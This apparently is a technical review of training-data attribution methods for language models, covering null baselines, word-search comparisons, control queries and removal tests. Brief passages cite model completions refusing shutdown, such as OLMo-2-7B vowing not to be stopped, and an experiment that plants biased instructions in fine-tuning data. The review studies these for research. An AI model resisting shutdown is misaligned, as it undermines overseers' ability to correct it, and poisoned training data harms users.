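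The steepest slope, −0.45, is for a question that asks for the slope of the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92). The larger model's top document for it is a web page about a lunar eclipse in December 1946, seen from an island in Kiribati. Ruis and colleagues found no other query with an unrelated document in first place, but they did see other apparently irrelevant documents in the larger model's rankings and none in the smaller model's. They accept that noise may have produced the steeper slopes, but argue that noise should affect factual and reasoning questions alike. This argument is weakened by the fact that the 20 slope questions differ only in their numbers, so one outlier could distort many of their rankings at once.

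The two findings are compatible because one concerns amounts and the other proportions. If the documents in a scan contribute 100 units to a factual answer and the top tenth accounts for 30 percent, that tenth contributes 30 units. If they contribute 20 units to a reasoning answer and the top tenth accounts for 40 percent, it contributes 8. The low total for reasoning may have more than one cause. The calculation treats attention as fixed, so documents that shaped the attention heads would not show up in the scores, and Ruis and colleagues cite work that locates some forms of reasoning in those heads.

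### What a partial scan can miss

Ruis and colleagues also give an explanation that would reverse their conclusion. The models might depend on a few specific documents for each reasoning question, and these might be so rare that a random sample of 2.5 billion tokens contains none of them for any of the 60 distinct questions. The sampled documents would then have low scores because the important ones are elsewhere in the corpus.

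They think this unlikely and offer three replies:

1. The top documents for reasoning questions are clearly relevant, and the scan does contain answers to many of the reasoning steps, but those answers do not have much influence.
2. The scores of the 5 million documents correlate strongly across questions of the same type.
3. The patterns do not hold for the control queries.

They add that a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers, and they describe their case as evidence rather than proof.

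If Cohere's corpus held a trillion tokens, the scan covered 0.25 percent of it. If each of the 60 questions had one decisive document, the scan would have had an 86 percent chance (0.9975^60) of missing all 60. With 20 decisive documents per question, that chance would fall to 5 percent, and with 100 it would be negligible. The rival explanation, that the scan missed the decisive documents, is therefore plausible only if there are fewer than about 20 per question.

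The reply about reasoning steps is the strongest of the three, because it concerns documents that are not rare. On the same assumption about the corpus, the 43 scanned documents that contain a step from one of the smaller model's 40 reasoning questions imply at least 17,000 such documents in the full corpus, or more than 400 per question, and most of those scanned ranked low. The correlation is a much weaker reply. It shows that the scanned documents affect similar questions in similar ways, which could be true even if a decisive document lies outside the scan. The control queries had higher and more varied totals than the reasoning questions, which shows that low and steady influence is not just a result of how the questions look, but they provide no evidence about what the scan left out.

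The heavy tail makes the same problem worse for Grosse and colleagues. The highest score expected in a random scan grows in proportion to the number of documents raised to the power 1/(α−1). For the shutdown exponent, a scan ten times as large should produce a top score about six times as high, or a little under three times as high under the printed formula's convention. Both figures assume that the fitted curve continues beyond the observed scores. Regardless of the curve, the top document in a random 0.25 percent of a corpus will, on average, rank about 400th in the whole corpus. The passage about Hal ranked first among at least ten million sequences, so it could be strongly influential and still rank below hundreds of others in the whole corpus.

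### A method that assumes few documents matter

A more recent method, *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026), gives much more concentrated influence scores. The researchers divide the training data into overlapping random subsets and train a small "steering operator" for each one. The operator adjusts the model's internal activations to imitate the effect of further training on that subset. The researchers apply every operator to a query and record how the prediction changes. They then use the Lasso, a regression method that penalises non-zero scores, to find document scores that add up to the recorded changes.

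Tests of the method on four small models, with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, measured how concentrated the scores were. One measure was the Gini coefficient, often used for income inequality, which is 0 if every document has the same influence and close to 1 if one document has all of it. Another was top-10% coverage, the share of total influence, positive or negative, that comes from the top tenth of documents.

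| Data | Scores equal to zero | Gini coefficient | Top-10% coverage | Median number of non-zero documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, four models | 100% (rounded) | 0.988–0.998 | 100% | 53–56 |
| Fine-tuning, Alpaca | 68% | 0.89 | 90% | 16,732 |
| Fine-tuning, FLAN | 67% | 0.80 | 82% | 32,873 |
| Fine-tuning, Tulu | 60% | 0.78 | 80% | 36,014 |
| Fine-tuning, SafeRLHF | 68% | 0.12 | 18% | 80,672 |

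The method itself produces much of the concentration in the pretraining rows, so a list of about 55 documents may not be a complete account of a prediction. The Lasso sets most scores to exactly zero, and a stronger penalty leaves fewer documents. The method's mathematical guarantee also assumes that few documents matter. By the scaling rule that Dagli and colleagues use, their largest setting, with 1,000 subsets and 11.4 million documents, has enough measurements to identify about 85 influential documents. If thousands contribute, as Grosse and colleagues believe, the guarantee does not apply. Dagli and colleagues also checked the assumption on image classifiers and found concentrated influence, but the check is not independent because it used scores from the same method.

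Some of the numbers do not fit the stated definitions either. If 68 percent of scores are zero, the Gini coefficient must be at least 0.68 and the top tenth of documents must hold at least 31 percent of the total influence, so the SafeRLHF row cannot be right as printed. The pretraining Gini coefficients are slightly too low for a list with about 55 non-zero scores among millions.

In a separate test of the recovered scores, the researchers retrained models on 256 random subsets of the pretraining data and compared the actual changes in prediction with those the scores implied. The average rank correlation was between 0.16 and 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That was better than any rival method they ran, and chance differences between training runs limit how high it can go. Still, with a correlation this low, documents that received a score of zero could have had considerable influence.

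The researchers also took a single training step on each query's top 10, 20 or 50 documents and compared the result with a step on random ones. Across the four models, the difference in average log-probability per token ranged from −0.0125 to +0.0055. Dagli and colleagues count negative values as a success, but under their written formula a negative value means the top documents raised the probability less than random ones did. Under either sign convention, the differences are very small for documents that supposedly hold all the influence.

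In one example, OLMo-2-7B, an open model, completed the prompt "When humans try to shut me down, I will" with a vow not to be silenced or stopped. Among the training texts scored, the most influential was advice to federal contractors on preparing for a US government shutdown.

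## Null baselines for a list of top documents

Any ranking of documents has a top ten, even if the scores are random. Suppose a method gave each of 10 million documents a score drawn from a bell curve, without looking at the query. The highest score would be expected to fall about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean (the usual formula, √(2 ln N), gives an upper bound of 5.7), and the tenth-highest about 4.8. A researcher could list those ten documents as "most influential", but the list would carry no information about the model.

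Real influence scores have heavier tails than a bell curve, so extreme scores are more likely to occur by chance. If the random scores followed a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model for heavy-tailed data, the highest of 10 million would typically lie more than 100 standard deviations above the mean. Ranking first or scoring far above the average document is therefore not enough alone to show that a document is connected to the query.

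The more documents a scan covers, the more unrelated documents are likely to outrank the true source of a fact by chance. If unrelated documents' scores follow a bell curve, a true source scoring 4 standard deviations above the mean would rank first against 300 of them about 99 percent of the time. Against 19.6 million, about 620 unrelated documents would outrank it.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) tested TRAK, an earlier gradient-based method, on finding sentences that state a given fact. The measure was mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. TRAK scored 0.401 against 300 alternatives and 0.001 against 19.6 million. Chang and colleagues attribute most of this failure,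 which the smaller test had hidden, to how TRAK computes and scales its gradients, so chance is not the whole explanation.

### Five baselines and the claims they test

A null baseline is the result the same procedure would give if the claimed relation were absent. A researcher might claim any of several relations, and each needs its own baseline.

| Null baseline | What the researcher compares the list with | Claim it tests |
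|---|---|---|
| Random documents | Documents drawn by chance from the same scan | The top documents have something to do with the query |
| Lexical retrieval | The documents that a word search ranks highest | The ranking reflects the model and not only shared words |
| Another query's documents | The top documents for an unrelated query | The documents are specific to this query |
| Control queries | The scores for a query that looks similar but lacks the property under study | The result depends on that property |
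| Source base rates | Each source's share of the whole corpus or scan | Some kinds of source have unusual influence |

Suppose that one document in 1,000 in a scan is about an artificial mind that wants to survive, and that all ten of the top documents for a refusal to be shut down are on this theme. The chance that ten random documents would all be on this theme is one in 10³⁰. Even two on-theme documents would appear in only about one in 22,000 random lists of ten. A reader who would accept any of 200 equally rare themes would still see such a pair in fewer than 1 percent of random lists. Almost any method that uses the query will therefore beat the random null.

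For most claims about what a model has learned, the null baseline that matters is the lexical one, a search for words in the query. The shutdown prompt contains "experiment", "consent" and "shut you down", and the reply contains "existing" and "learning". In a scan of 10 million documents, about 10,000 would be on the theme, and a search for those words might well put ten of them at the top. The search doesn't use the model, so it would return the same ten for a model that had learned nothing. If the influence ranking also has ten on-theme documents in its top ten, the theme could come entirely from the query's vocabulary.

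An influence score can agree with a word search and still be right, because documents that share words with a query may really be the ones that raised its probability, as seems to be true of the smaller models in Grosse and colleagues' study. The useful evidence is in the documents that the two methods rank differently. The passage about Hal shares little wording with the refusal apart from "I enjoy", so a word search would probably not rank it first. It is harder to guess how many of the other nine documents a word search would have found, but running one takes very little compute.

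### Base rates: where the top documents come from

Ruis and colleagues divided each dataset's share of their top k documents by its share of the training data, so random drawing would give a multiplier of 1. Among the top 50 documents for reasoning queries, StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, had a multiplier of 50 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 62 for the 35-billion-parameter model. A collection of maths and trivia had multipliers of 24 and 21. For factual queries, the same collection had multipliers of 27 and 16, and Wikipedia had 5 and 6.

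The paper's main text gives a smaller figure, with StackExchange appearing ten times more often than expected in the top portions of the rankings. The two figures probably refer to different depths, because the multipliers fall towards 1 as k grows. No source can fill more than the whole list, so a multiplier of 62 means that StackExchange makes up less than 1.7 percent of the training data.

Ruis and colleagues also used random documents as a baseline. For the smaller model, they took the 500 documents that appeared most often among the top 5,000 for the reasoning queries and classified them by the skill they involved. They did the same for three random sets of 500. Code made up the vast majority of the influential documents but a small fraction of the random ones.

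Both comparisons show that code is over-represented, which Ruis and colleagues take as evidence that it matters for mathematical reasoning. Two of their other results weaken that interpretation. The bottom of the ranking, where documents make the completion less likely, has almost the same mix of sources as the top. Code and StackExchange are also over-represented near the top for the control queries, which need no reasoning. Only arXiv papers were clearly less over-represented for the controls than for the reasoning queries.

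The result therefore beats the base-rate null but mostly fails the control null. Code may have unusually strong effects, in both directions, on any completion that contains numbers or a step-by-step layout. Gradient size cannot be the only reason, because the researchers divided each score by it before looking at the sources. The controls also mention slopes and quantities, so they may draw on some of the same knowledge as the real questions.

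### Control queries: procedure or appearance

The strongest argument in that study is that a document's score for one slope question predicts its score for another. But this could be because slope questions look alike. To test that explanation, the study correlated the scores of all 5 million documents for every pair of queries, including the 20 control queries.

Ruis and colleagues mostly found no correlation for the controls. For the smaller model, the scores for slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32 with each other, but only 0.05 with the scores for a control query that states a slope of −22 and then asks for it. For the larger model, the control queries' correlations with the other groups stayed between 0.05 and 0.10. They treat 0.10 as a floor, since similar formatting or subject matter seems enough to produce a correlation of that size.

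They also applied a stricter test. For each type of reasoning question, they found the highest correlation between any question of that type and any non-reasoning query. They then counted how many pairs of questions within the type had a higher correlation. Each type has 20 questions, which make 190 pairs.

| Type of question | Model | Pairs above the highest outside correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 (73%) |
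| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 (63%) |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 (44%) |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 (18%) |

The average correlation for linear equations is 0.16, lower than the 0.38 between two control queries. One of those queries asks how many kids are in a bus that has 21 kids in it, and the other asks the same about marbles in a jar. Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial features can explain most of the correlation for linear equations, so they claim the effect for only three of their four combinations of model and task.

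Formatting accounts for some of the correlation elsewhere. Two slope questions put to the smaller model had the same answer, −22, and nearly identical working, but one completion had fewer line breaks. Their correlation was 0.55, well below the 0.89 for the larger model's pair that differed only in its numbers. Two factual questions, about the chemical symbol for gold and the larva of a housefly, correlated at 0.63, although all they have in common is that both are short "what" questions with a short answer in quotation marks. Format does not always have this effect, since a similarly matched pair of factual questions for the larger model correlated at only 0.08.

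When a control prompt already states the slope, the model doesn't need to calculate it, so the completion lacks both the procedure and most of the layout that goes with it. The gap between 0.32 and 0.05 could come from either absence. A tighter control would keep the steps, headings and line breaks of a slope calculation but apply a meaningless rule to the numbers.

### Documents from another query

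Some documents score high for almost every query, so the simplest check on a list of top documents is whether the same documents also appear for unrelated queries. The lists for factual questions pass this check. Document scores for two factual questions had an average correlation of 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger, so a document that mattered for one question usually did not matter for another.

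Human judges could run a version of this test without statistics. Grosse and colleagues showed crowdworkers the top documents for seven queries, always paired with the right query. The workers could instead have received the seven lists and the seven queries unpaired and tried to match them. A judge who guessed at random would get one match right on average and would have a 1 in 5,040 chance of getting all seven right. Success would show that the lists are specific to their queries, but lists from a word search would also be easy to match, so the lexical null would still be necessary.

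### Plain gradient products

Grosse and colleagues ran a different kind of baseline that tests the method rather than the list. They ranked 100,000 sequences for the 810-million-parameter model twice, once with their full method and once with a plain product of the query and document gradients, without the curvature correction.

For the shutdown query, the plain product ranked a rambling craft tutorial about pockets and photo mats first. For the query on measuring inflation, its top document was a page explaining salvage titles and airbag damage on used cars, while the full method's was an article on Social Security payments that names the Consumer Price Index. For the inflation query, 36 of the full method's top 50 documents contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation", compared with 10 of the plain product's.

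The comparison is good evidence that the curvature correction does something useful and that the scores aren't arbitrary. But success was judged by shared words, and a word search for "inflation" would probably score 50 out of 50, so the comparison doesn't show whether the scores add anything to a word search. The counts of 36 and 10 also need to be compared with the count for 50 random sequences, because "measure" is a common word.

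### A word search against an influence method

Chang and colleagues ran the lexical null on a large scale. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the English part of C4, an open collection of web pages with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They scored every passage, so their scan covered the whole corpus, unlike the scans in the two main case studies.

Their influence method, TrackStar, compares gradients in four steps:

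1. It divides each entry of a gradient by that parameter's typical gradient size, which the training software had already recorded.
2. It compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection. Even so, the stored gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes.
3. It applies a curvature correction that also plays down whatever the test queries have in common, such as the wording of the question template. Without this step, passages that merely resembled the template kept appearing near the top.
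4. It scales every gradient to the same length, so that long or odd passages do not dominate.

The score is the cosine similarity between the processed gradients of the query and the passage. Steps 3 and 4 build part of the "another query's documents" null into the method, since both lower the scores of passages that would otherwise score high on many queries.

The queries were 5,415 facts, each phrased as a prompt with a short answer, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:" and "USA". The baselines were two search methods that don't use the trained model: BM25, a standard word search that gives rare words more weight, and Gecko, a Google model that finds texts with similar meanings.

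The researchers used a separate language model to judge whether the top passages stated the fact. When people checked 100 of its positive and 100 of its negative verdicts, they found that 13 percent of the positive and 11 percent of the negative verdicts were wrong. The researchers also measured the passages' effect on the model with the tail-patch score. Starting from the finished model, they took one further training step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the answer changed. They averaged the change over the top ten passages for each query and then over all the queries.

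| Method, searching all of C4 | Mean reciprocal rank | Fact stated in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient product, lengths not equalised | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine, no curvature correction | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

The word search, BM25, succeeded far more often than TrackStar in finding a passage that states the fact. But the passages that TrackStar found raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much. In a smaller test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, a training step on sentences that the dataset lists as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 percent, compared with 0.90 percent for TrackStar's choices and 0.41 percent for BM25's.

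### Why the two measures disagree

As with famous quotations, a sentence that states a fact can have little effect on a model that already knows it. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason their method finds fewer fact-stating passages for the most common facts, which occur at least 10,000 times in the corpus. The method measures the effect of a training step on the finished model, and a passage that taught the fact early in training may no longer have any effect by then.

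A passage can also raise the probability of an answer without stating the fact. For the prompt "Disneyland is named after" and the answer "Walt Disney", TrackStar's top passage was about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw. The passage is unrelated to Disney but repeats the pattern of a place named after a person. For the claim that the Ethiopian runner Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was the biography of a professor with the same first name. Another passage stated that a Dutch poet was born in Amsterdam, which supports the answer that his native language was Dutch. Chang and colleagues found that 62 percent of the top passages contained at least part of the answer's name, so many of them may make that answer more likely for any question.

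Some of the disagreement is noise. For the prompt "Cadillac was formed in the city of" and the completion "Detroit", the top-ranked passage advertised a podcast about the film *Happy Gilmore*. The researchers found that gradient methods sometimes favour long or repetitive texts, and suspect that small, loosely related effects add up over a whole passage.

Each measure also suits one kind of method. Questions about facts contain rare names, and so do the passages that answer them, so a word search finds those passages easily. The tail-patch score favours gradient methods, because the first-order effect of one training step is a product of the query and document gradients. TrackStar's win on that measure is therefore less surprising, though it was not guaranteed, since the plain product scored only +0.04 percent. Equalising the gradients' lengths raised tail-patch scores, although Chang and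 colleagues point out that it could have been expected to lower them, because it removes passages with large overall effects. The increase suggests that many of those large effects were noise.

That table has no row for a training step on random passages. The plain product's near-zero score partly makes up for this, since it shows that an extra step does not by itself raise the answer's probability. The more recent *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports results for random training samples alongside BM25, Gecko and TrackStar, to show how much its measure varies by chance.

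The two measures moved closer together as the models grew from 154 million to 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. TrackStar's top passages increasingly stated the fact, both in larger models and later in training. Chang and colleagues infer that more capable models rely more on text that supports their answers. If the trend continues, a word search and an influence ranking will find more of the same documents, and the influence lists will become easier to understand but harder to distinguish from the lexical null.

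### How strong the lexical null is

Whether a word search beats an influence method depends largely on how many rare words the query shares with its source. Yu and colleagues note that earlier comparisons disagree, with the word search BM25 ahead in some and behind in others, and that the tests differ in too many ways to show why. They changed one feature of the test at a time, using a 4-billion-parameter model that they had taught invented facts.

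EK-FAC, the method behind the two main case studies, found 70 percent of the true sources for facts about made-up computer functions when each fact had one document, and 45 percent when each had 50. Yu and colleagues then added decoy documents that had the same format as the query but were about a different function. The decoys lowered EK-FAC's score further and reduced TRAK's to zero. BM25 did well throughout because the function's invented name appeared in both the query and the source.

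The researchers trace much of the failure to averaging. Only a few words of a document carry the evidence for a fact, and averaging over all its words obscures that evidence. With the decoys present, a plain gradient product found 1 percent of the true sources. It found all of them once the researchers changed the loss and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. A gradient method that does worse than a word search may therefore have a fixable fault, and its poor result shows little about whether influence itself follows shared words.

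*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, uses consistently corrupted labels so that word overlap no longer points to the right source. In this setting, attribution methods outperformed BM25, which ranks documents by word overlap, although BM25 had often won in earlier versions of the task.

The benchmark of invented encyclopedia articles in *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) provides a stricter lexical null. For each article, it includes "anti-documents" that keep the topic, the name and much of the wording but delete or alter the facts needed to answer the questions. A method that only detects resemblance should rank these decoys near the top. The best of eleven text-search baselines placed a valid source in its top ten for 37.3 percent of the questions, averaged over nine models and five ways of phrasing the question. A ranker trained to reject the decoys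 did so for 52.2 percent. That ranker is not an influence function, but the decoys would test one equally well.

Sindlinger and colleagues built the control into the score. They studied four points of grammar and a set of facts, in small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each point or fact, they trained a second model without the sentences that showed it, and kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. They then scored each of 5 million sampled training sentences twice, once for a correct test sentence such as "The boy hurt himself" and once for its incorrect version, "The boy hurt herself". For each fact, they added the sentences they had removed to the sample. Taking the difference between the two scores removes the effect of whatever the two test sentences have in common.

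By this measure, up to 86 percent of the top ten sentences had the property when the test concerned phrases such as "There are few cars". For sentences with "himself" and similar words, the best influence method reached only 30 percent, while BM25 reached 100 percent, probably because the twins differ by a single word and BM25 only had to search for that word. BM25 matched the best influence method on one other point of grammar and did worse on the remaining two and on facts. It did poorly on facts partly because the subtraction left only the name of the answer to search for, and it did much better when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone.

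An ordinary top-k list also ranks by the correct sentence alone. In three of the five settings, this gave roughly the same list as the subtraction. It failed to bring up the right examples for "himself" sentences and for words such as "anymore", which need a negative context. An ordinary list can therefore miss the property of interest even when the model learned it from identifiable sentences. For a refusal to be shut down, the equivalent would be to subtract the scores for a reply that agrees to the shutdown in the same words and tone.

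For facts, even the subtraction mostly found partial matches. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two names, and 19 percent mentioned both. This agrees with Chang and colleagues' finding, in a much larger model, that many influential passages support an answer by making its name more familiar.

### Chance in the training run

All of these baselines take the trained model as given. But training starts from random parameters and processes documents in a random order, so a second run on the same data would produce a different model and perhaps a different list. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that influence should describe how a document shifts the distribution of models that training might produce. In a small curve-fitting example, removing one data point moved the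 average prediction the most, while removing another barely moved the average but made the predictions vary sharply from run to run, so a score based on averages would rank the second point low.

Influence scores can be severely unstable. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, in *f-INE* (2025), trained a small image classifier twice, changing only the order of two training images. One of those images received a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. This happened with influence functions, TRAK and a third method that tracks gradients during training.

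Their remedy is to treat influence as a hypothesis test. Imagine many training runs, half with a certain document and half without it, and an observer who sees only one result of a run, such as the model's loss on a test question. The observer has to guess whether the document was present. If the guesses are no better than chance, the document made no difference that stands out from the randomness of training. If they are nearly always right, it mattered a great deal. The null hypothesis is that the document was in the training data, and the observer can make two kinds of error. With α as the rate of false alarms (guessing that the document was missing when it was present) and β as the rate of misses, the influence is

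$$
\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta)
$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. A document with no effect has μ = 0. If the observer allows 5 percent false alarms and misses half of the cases where the document was absent, μ is about 1.64.

Thousands of runs per document would take far too much computation, so the f-INE algorithm estimates μ from a single run. At many points during training, it measures how similar the test question's gradient is to that of a random batch that includes the document, and to that of a batch that does not. It then measures how easily one could tell the two sets of measurements apart. Mathematics from differential privacy, a field that studies whether an outsider can detect one person's record in a dataset, shows that the effects of many small training steps combine into a single bell-curve comparison, which one number, μ, can describe.

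Panda and colleagues tried this on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. They added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to a clean fine-tuning dataset. The resulting model gave more negative answers on both subjects, so the biased instructions should rank high. f-INE put more than 60 percent of the Biden instructions in the top 20 percent of its ranking. LESS, a similar method that averages the gradient comparisons, put 44 percent there, and a random ranking would put 20 percent there on average. Across three training runs, f-INE's scores varied 64 percent less than those from LESS, relative to their average size.

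Averaging can miss an influential training example. One biased instruction was to write a short story about Biden's childhood, and the response contained only a few negative remarks. LESS left it out of its top 10 percent because its gradient comparisons were ordinary on average. A few of them were far outside the usual range, though, and f-INE gave the instruction a μ of 2.64, which means that an observer who allowed 5 percent false alarms would detect its absence about 84 percent of the time.

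The evidence for f-INE is still limited. Three runs are few for measuring variation, and the test used a small fine-tuning set instead of a pretraining corpus. The algorithm also tries many cut-offs between the two sets of measurements and keeps the one that gives the largest μ. Picking the largest of many noisy values overstates influence, so even a document with no effect would usually receive a nonzero score. Researchers would need to run f-INE on documents with no effect to learn how large μ must be to indicate influence.

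Neither of the main case studies repeated its training run, which would have been very expensive at that scale. The closest thing to a repeat is a comparison between Ruis and colleagues' two models, which had the same training data. For the 36 prompts that both models answered, the correlation between their scores for the 5 million documents averaged 0.02. The highest correlation, 0.19, was for the prompt about the capital of Belgium, to which both models gave the same completion.

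Ruis and colleagues connect the disagreement between the two models' influence scores to the finding that larger models draw on more abstractly related text. They may be right, but the models also differ in their random starting points, and the scores contain errors. A second training run of the smaller model would separate these explanations. If the two runs' scores agreed, the difference between the models would come from their size. If the runs disagreed as much as the models do, the documents at the top of each list would partly depend on the particular run that produced them.

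## Whether top-ranked documents change a model more than random ones

The null baselines don't change the model's training, so a more direct test is to retrain the model on different data. Researchers rank the training documents for a set of queries, remove the top k and train the model again. They then do the same after removing k random documents, because removing any k documents changes a model a little. If the scores estimate real influence, the model trained without the top-ranked documents should do worse on the queries than the one trained without the random documents. Shuffling the data differently also changes a model a little, so researchers train several models for each condition. They can also reverse the test by training only on the chosen documents. The tail-patch score is a related test that needs less compute, because it takes one more training step on the finished model instead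 of retraining it.

### Removing thousands of examples

Ruis and colleagues ran removal tests to justify their use of EK-FAC. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on a small dataset and scored every example for its influence on 50 validation items. They then removed the examples ranked highest by EK-FAC, those ranked highest by a plain gradient product, or random examples. For each condition, they fine-tuned the original model five times on the remaining examples.

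They began with GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, and Wikitext-2, a set of Wikipedia text. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. After they removed 300 random documents, perplexity averaged 22.15. It averaged 22.45 after removal by gradient product and 23.05 after removal by EK-FAC, and the spread over five runs was at most 0.05. The effect is small but far larger than the noise. Another test seems to be the reverse one, in which they kept only the top documents. With 50 documents, perplexity was 25.96 for EK-FAC's choices and 27.40 for random ones. (Their text describes removing the lowest-ranked documents instead, but perplexity falls as the number of documents grows, which fits keeping them.)

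They then tested accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on two reading-comprehension datasets. In DROP, the model writes a short answer that often requires counting or subtraction. In RACE, it picks from several options. The table gives the average share of correct answers and the spread over five runs.

| Examples removed | Random | Gradient product | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, 500 of 8,000 | 0.61 ± 0.05 | 0.55 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.03 |
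| DROP, 1,000 of 8,000 | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.49 ± 0.02 | 0.50 ± 0.04 |
| DROP, 2,000 of 8,000 | 0.57 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.06 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |
| RACE, 1,000 of 10,000 | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.84 ± 0.01 | 0.80 ± 0.04 |
| RACE, 2,500 of 10,000 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |

On DROP, removing the top 2,000 examples in the EK-FAC ranking clearly lowers accuracy more than removing 2,000 random ones. The gap is 19 percentage points, more than three times the spread. The 7-point gap on RACE is much weaker evidence, since it amounts to three or four of the 50 questions and the ranges overlap. Ranking by the plain gradient product produces 14 of the 19 points on DROP. Ruis and colleagues suggest that EK-FAC's curvature correction matters more in longer training, and here they trained for only one pass through the data.

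These are fine-tuning sets, whose examples have the same format as the test questions. The documents that researchers print come from pretraining corpora, and neither of the two main case studies included a removal test on pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues say that even a test on a subset of the pretraining data for a 7-billion-parameter model would take an enormous amount of computation. The sets they removed from fine-tuning data are also much larger than a printed list. A quarter of the documents they scanned would be 1.25 million.

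*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to pretraining. Zachary Coalson and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text and ranked the documents with EK-FAC by their influence on toxic output. Dropping the top 10 percent of documents cut toxicity by 10 percent at most. Dropping half of them cut it by 33 percent but made perplexity 21 percent worse. The document scores reflected real toxic passages, but also shared function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the team subtracted the influence on non-toxic queries and penalised small clusters of high-scoring tokens, about 2 percent of the total, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10, so the document ranking had contained a real signal.

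### Sets small enough to print

Schoenegger and Roth tested sets of 1, 5, 10 and 25 examples, which are small enough for a person to read. They used one-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2 and a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. They ranked the fine-tuning examples with two gradient-based methods, DataInf and LESS, and with BM25, a word-search method.

Their selection relevance score measures how well the chosen examples can stand in for the test case. Let g be the gradient for the test prompt and its answer, and let g₁ to g_k be the gradients of the chosen examples. The researchers look for weights t₁ to t_k that make the weighted average of the examples' gradients as close to g as possible. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The score, in decibels, is

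$$
10\log_{10}\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g-\sum_i t_i g_i\rVert^2}
$$

where E is an average over test cases. A score of 10 means that the squared error is a tenth of the squared length of g. A score of 0 is what a researcher would get by using no examples and guessing a gradient of zero, and a negative score is worse than that. The table gives the scores for sets of ten.

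| How they chose ten examples | DataInf and LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | −21.5 and −21.8 | 22.2 |
| Highest-ranked, balanced against coverage (λ = 0.5) | −19.5 and −19.8 | 30.0 |
| Random | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Scores closest to zero | −0.1 | −1.0 |

The top row shows the examples that should most raise the probability of the answer, which are the ones an ordinary printed list would contain. Choosing the largest scores in either direction did slightly worse still. Across all four set sizes combined, the gradient-based top picks also did worse than random ones. Balancing influence against coverage closed only about 2 decibels of the 19-decibel gap between the top picks and random selection.

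A score of −21.5 means that the squared error is about 140 times the squared length of g. A weighted average cannot be longer than its longest member, so some of the chosen examples must have gradients at least ten times as long as the test prompt's. This fits the earlier finding that outliers collect at the top of influence rankings. The score can also be poor when the direction is right. If ten examples had gradients in exactly the right direction but 11 times as long as g, the set would score −20, because the weights must add up to 1 and so cannot shrink them. Schoenegger and Roth tried other constraints in preliminary experiments, including one without the sum rule, and saw no substantial change in the order of the strategies. The comparison with random choice therefore probably holds without the rule, but the size of the gap depends on it.

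The bottom row also requires careful interpretation. Schoenegger and Roth argue that the least influential examples suit an explanation meant to support a prediction, because removing them would disturb the prediction least. But a score of −0.1 is almost exactly what an empty set would get. Such examples score better than random ones because they add almost nothing, and a reader would learn very little from them.

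To check the score, the researchers took one training step on each chosen set of examples and another on a random set of the same size, then compared how probable the original answer became. When the chosen set was the test case itself, the probability rose more than with a random example 98.5 percent of the time, so the check can detect a relevant example. For sets with low relevance, the difference from random centred on zero. The correlation between relevance and the training effect was only 0.09 over all sets, but 0.58 among sets that scored above 0 decibels.

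That last figure comes mainly from BM25, the word search. For its sets above 0 decibels, the correlation was 0.48 to 0.53 across the three models. For sets from DataInf and LESS, it was negative in all three, from −0.06 to −0.42. A good score therefore predicts a helpful training step when word overlap chose the examples, but not when gradients did. Schoenegger and Roth say they cannot tell whether the gradient methods misjudge influence or something else lowers their scores. One possibility is that the matching examples were in the data but had stopped affecting the model by the end of training.

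### Why large sets can pass and tiny ones fail

The removal results and the results for tiny sets look contradictory, but they differ in two ways that matter.

Ruis and colleagues removed between 6 and 25 percent of a dataset, whereas ten examples out of 86,600 are about 0.01 percent. If outliers fill five of the first ten places and 50 of the first 2,000, they make up half of a ten-document list but only 2.5 percent of a removed set of 2,000. Averaging scores also reduces random error, by a factor of about 45 for 2,000 documents but only about three for ten. A noisy ranking can therefore divide a dataset into a more useful and a less useful part even when its first ten entries are a poor sample.

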